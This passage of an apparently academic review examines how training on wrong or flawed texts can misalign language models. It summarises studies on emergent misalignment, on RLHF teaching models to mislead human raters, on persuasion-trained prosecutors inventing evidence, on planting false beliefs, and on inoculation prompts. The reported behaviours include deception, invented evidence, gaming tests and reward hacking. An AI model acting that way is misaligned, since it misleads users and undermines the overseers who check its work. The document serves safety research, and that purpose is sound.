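Training on wrong answers can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

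Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with ordinary wrong answers in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects (health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science), with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer.

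The copies trained on correct answers behaved normally, while those trained on wrong answers became misaligned to a similar degree whatever subject the answers covered. One copy trained on wrong car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or print counterfeit notes. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for training critics, because subtle errors are the most useful to practice on.

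The share of wrong answers that caused misalignment depended on the subject. In mixtures of good and bad examples, 25% was enough when the bad examples were subtly wrong health advice, but insecure code took 75%. At only 5%, the researchers found a warning sign inside the model, a pattern of activity they call the "toxic persona" feature. It responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

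A possible explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters, including bad ones, from the text it first trains on. Imitating a bad character makes wrong answers more likely, so training on wrong answers would strengthen that character, along with its other habits.

The misalignment caused by training on insecure code was easy to reverse, at least by the researchers' own test. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of it, and the same amount of correct health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned. With further training, the model given secure code became less likely to write insecure code than the model given health advice. Good examples from another subject may therefore hide the wider misbehavior better than they correct the original fault.

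The later *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping earlier often avoided it.

Training on flawed material can have a large effect on susceptible models, including making them less honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

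Misalignment can also persist undetected by the usual test. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 25.0% when the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python text, which made the questions resemble the training data. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with Python formatting was still 22.3%.

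They also trained on insecure code and then on good conversations. After 10,000 good conversations, the rate with the Python format had fallen to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without the format.

Another of their experiments more closely resembles training on a mix of sound and flawed texts. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, and the 20% that involved fish contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed the road trip in a bored user's message to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. If all the flawed answers in a training set concern one subject, a model may misbehave only when that subject comes up.

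Researchers still disagree about the cause. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would later produce bad answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment change substantially with the judge used, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It also notes that insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while wrong advice tends to make them give harmful recommendations.

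### Rewarding a model for being convincing

The critic in Google DeepMind's debate experiment learned to mislead because it could win that way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the same thing happens in a more common kind of training, where the reward approximates human approval.

They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of arguments about such stories and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for the problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

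People then judged answers from before and after this training. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The table's last column covers only questions the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
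| Stories, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct barely more often than before. On the stories, the model learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the raters thought of. When the researchers instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

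A result from Wen and colleagues bears on whether deliberate flaws can stand in for natural ones. They tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

The setup, however, gave the story model little chance to be honest. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the code cut each story to a small fraction of its length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what was left. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

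Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for stories with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% when they restored the full stories, used a newer model and made some smaller changes. When they kept the newer model and the smaller changes but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. It still did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model.

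They did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain the programming model, although about 30% of the programming problems had also lost part of their text. The raters in the 2024 study did make mistakes, but the story results mainly show what happens when neither the model nor its reward has access to the truth, and they reveal much less about ordinary training. A critic could face similar conditions if its judge can't check its objections.

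Other evidence suggests that training for approval encourages misleading language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and the selective use of true statements.

The clearest recent evidence comes from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had two small Qwen models act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Another model played the juror, and the prosecutor's reward depended mostly on how much the juror's belief in a conviction changed. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when the prosecutor made something up.

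The number of invented claims per case rose from about one to more than six against a juror who began with a 10% belief in conviction. Both models also invented more claims when they tried to persuade people to view a house or follow nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on. They became worse at recognizing invented claims too, so some of the inventions may have been mistakes rather than lies.

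The researchers then trained the models to detect false evidence while the models practiced persuasion. The examples included true items from the case, copies with one detail changed, paraphrases of true items and evidence the models had made up. This resembles training a critic on contrastive pairs, except that the model only judged each item true or false. Detection became nearly perfect, but the models used about as many misleading tactics as before. Penalizing those tactics reduced their use by more than half and had little effect on detection.

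Practice at spotting false claims did not make a model more honest. It did not make the model noticeably more deceptive either, which is somewhat reassuring about training critics on inserted errors. But a small harmful effect would have been hard to see, because the reward for persuasion was already leading the smaller model to invent evidence in nearly every case.

### Does it help to label a text as wrong?

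When a text says that a claim is false, a language model trained on it is more likely than a human reader to treat the claim as true.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to believe false claims, one at a time. For each claim, a model wrote 40,000 documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model used the false temperature in recipes and in code for a smart oven, and defended its false beliefs when another model argued against them.

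The researchers also added notices that the documents were false, including some that named the false parts. The notices helped only with egregiously false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model believed the documents about as strongly whether they were attributed to well-known institutions, invented ones or none.

They then asked trained models to find the error in a text containing the false claim. The models usually failed, except with the least plausible claims. If a critic learned an inserted error in this way, it would be unable to catch that error.

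A typical set of inserted errors is unlikely to teach a model false beliefs. Instilling a false belief usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents that all supported the same claim, whereas a set of flawed solutions contains thousands of different errors. The risk is greater if a developer produces the errors from a few templates or repeatedly inserts the same false formula.

A special marker may not confine the effect to the marked text either. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents so that it would accept any statement placed inside a tag. The paper measured how strongly the model's internal activity marked false statements as false. The training almost eliminated this signal for statements inside the tag, but also weakened it for statements elsewhere in the prompt.

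### Keeping the flaw out of the loss and adding a diagnosis

The Berkeley researchers left their inserted errors out of the training loss. Critique training usually leaves out the flawed text automatically, because it is part of the prompt.

Slocum and colleagues partly tested this safeguard outside critique training. They taught models false claims through conversations in which the assistant's replies repeated the claims. Leaving the user's messages out of the loss weakened the models' false beliefs. The test was only partial because the models still trained on replies that stated the falsehoods.

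*Critique Fine-Tuning* provides the best evidence from critique training. A model got worse at mathematics after imitating answers that were often wrong, but got much better after learning to write critiques of the same answers, so reading many wrong answers did not stop it from improving.

In that experiment, the model was not trained to write the wrong answers, and each answer came with a critique. Because the experiment combined these two safeguards, it can't show how much either one contributed. Researchers could separate their effects by training another copy of the model to write both the answer and the critique. The critiques also added a lot of correct mathematics, which could have offset some of the harm from the wrong answers. The tests covered only problem solving, so they would not have detected whether the model had become more willing to mislead people.

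Ryu and colleagues found that one of their models got worse after learning to reconstruct fallacious arguments without explaining their flaws. This is a reason to include explanations of the flaws in training, although the researchers did not test the same arguments with explanations.

### Telling the model that a flaw is wanted

In their original experiment, Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Unlike the models trained with the original requests, these did not become broadly misaligned. A helpful assistant might write insecure code for a teacher, so training on these examples is less likely to make the model behave like a malicious character.

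Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with a fixed instruction. Developers add a prompt that asks for the unwanted behavior during training and remove it afterward. Suppose the training examples contain a flaw 90% of the time, and the model would normally include one 5% of the time. Training then has to raise the model's rate by 85 points, and much of that change may carry over to ordinary use. If the prompt already gets the model to include a flaw 80% of the time, training only has to raise the rate by 10 points.

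*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) supports this explanation. Prompts that brought out the unwanted behavior more strongly before training protected the model better. This can be a problem in practice, because *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often failed to produce bad advice at all, perhaps because the original model refused.

Prompts can also still bring out the behavior after inoculation. In a separate paper with the same main title, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The model rarely misbehaved without that prompt, but it did when told that it was evil and, to some extent, when told that it wrote insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could also trigger misbehavior.

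They also tested inoculation on wrong answers to trivia questions, which are closer to the flawed texts used to train critics. The training prompt asked for obviously incorrect answers to trivia and truthful help with everything else. After GPT-4.1 trained on another model's wrong answers, it gave misaligned responses to 21.6% of the standard questions, which were not trivia, when given the same prompt. The rate was 11.6% after it trained on its own wrong answers, and similar or opposite prompts no longer caused any misalignment. Developers who use this safeguard would therefore do better to have the model write its own flawed examples.

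Stating the real purpose of the flaw did not fully solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues retested training on insecure code requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 behaved well on ordinary questions, but when a question mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed almost no effect.

The reassurance may also have to appear in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by cheating. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

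All of these tests trained models to produce bad code, bad advice or wrong answers, or to cheat, and none trained a critic. A critic trained to write correct diagnoses needs inoculation less, because its developers want that behavior. Inoculation is more relevant to a model that writes the flawed arguments.

### Keeping the flaw writer separate

Training a model to write flaws may also change its behavior more broadly. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became misaligned in several subjects, especially if it had not had safety training. Some of its chains of thought mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy".

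The sneaky prover in OpenAI's prover-verifier game also earned reward for wrong answers, but it was told to include a subtle flaw as a study aid. This instruction resembles the teaching requests in the insecure code experiments. It might have kept the model's ordinary behavior good while still allowing similar requests to trigger misbehavior.

Training separate models to write and find flaws should keep such effects out of the critic. Self-Play Critic did this with two copies of the same model, while OpenAI's game gave both of the prover's roles to one model. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether separation made the critic safer. A fair test would be to train one model in both roles and a separate pair on the same flaws, then compare their behavior outside the task, including on prompts that resemble the training data.

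Keeping the flaw writer separate from the critic does not prevent someone from misusing the flaw writer. Developers can avoid that risk by prompting an ordinary model to write the flaws, as in *Tampered ML*, so that no model is specially trained to deceive. The flaws may then be easier to detect, since an ordinary model isn't trained on which errors the critic misses.

The flawed texts need careful handling too. Wang and colleagues prompted ordinary GPT-4o to write subtly wrong answers, and training on them was enough to misalign other copies of the model. A critic's training set would become the same kind of data if someone removed the critiques and used the flawed solutions as answers to imitate.
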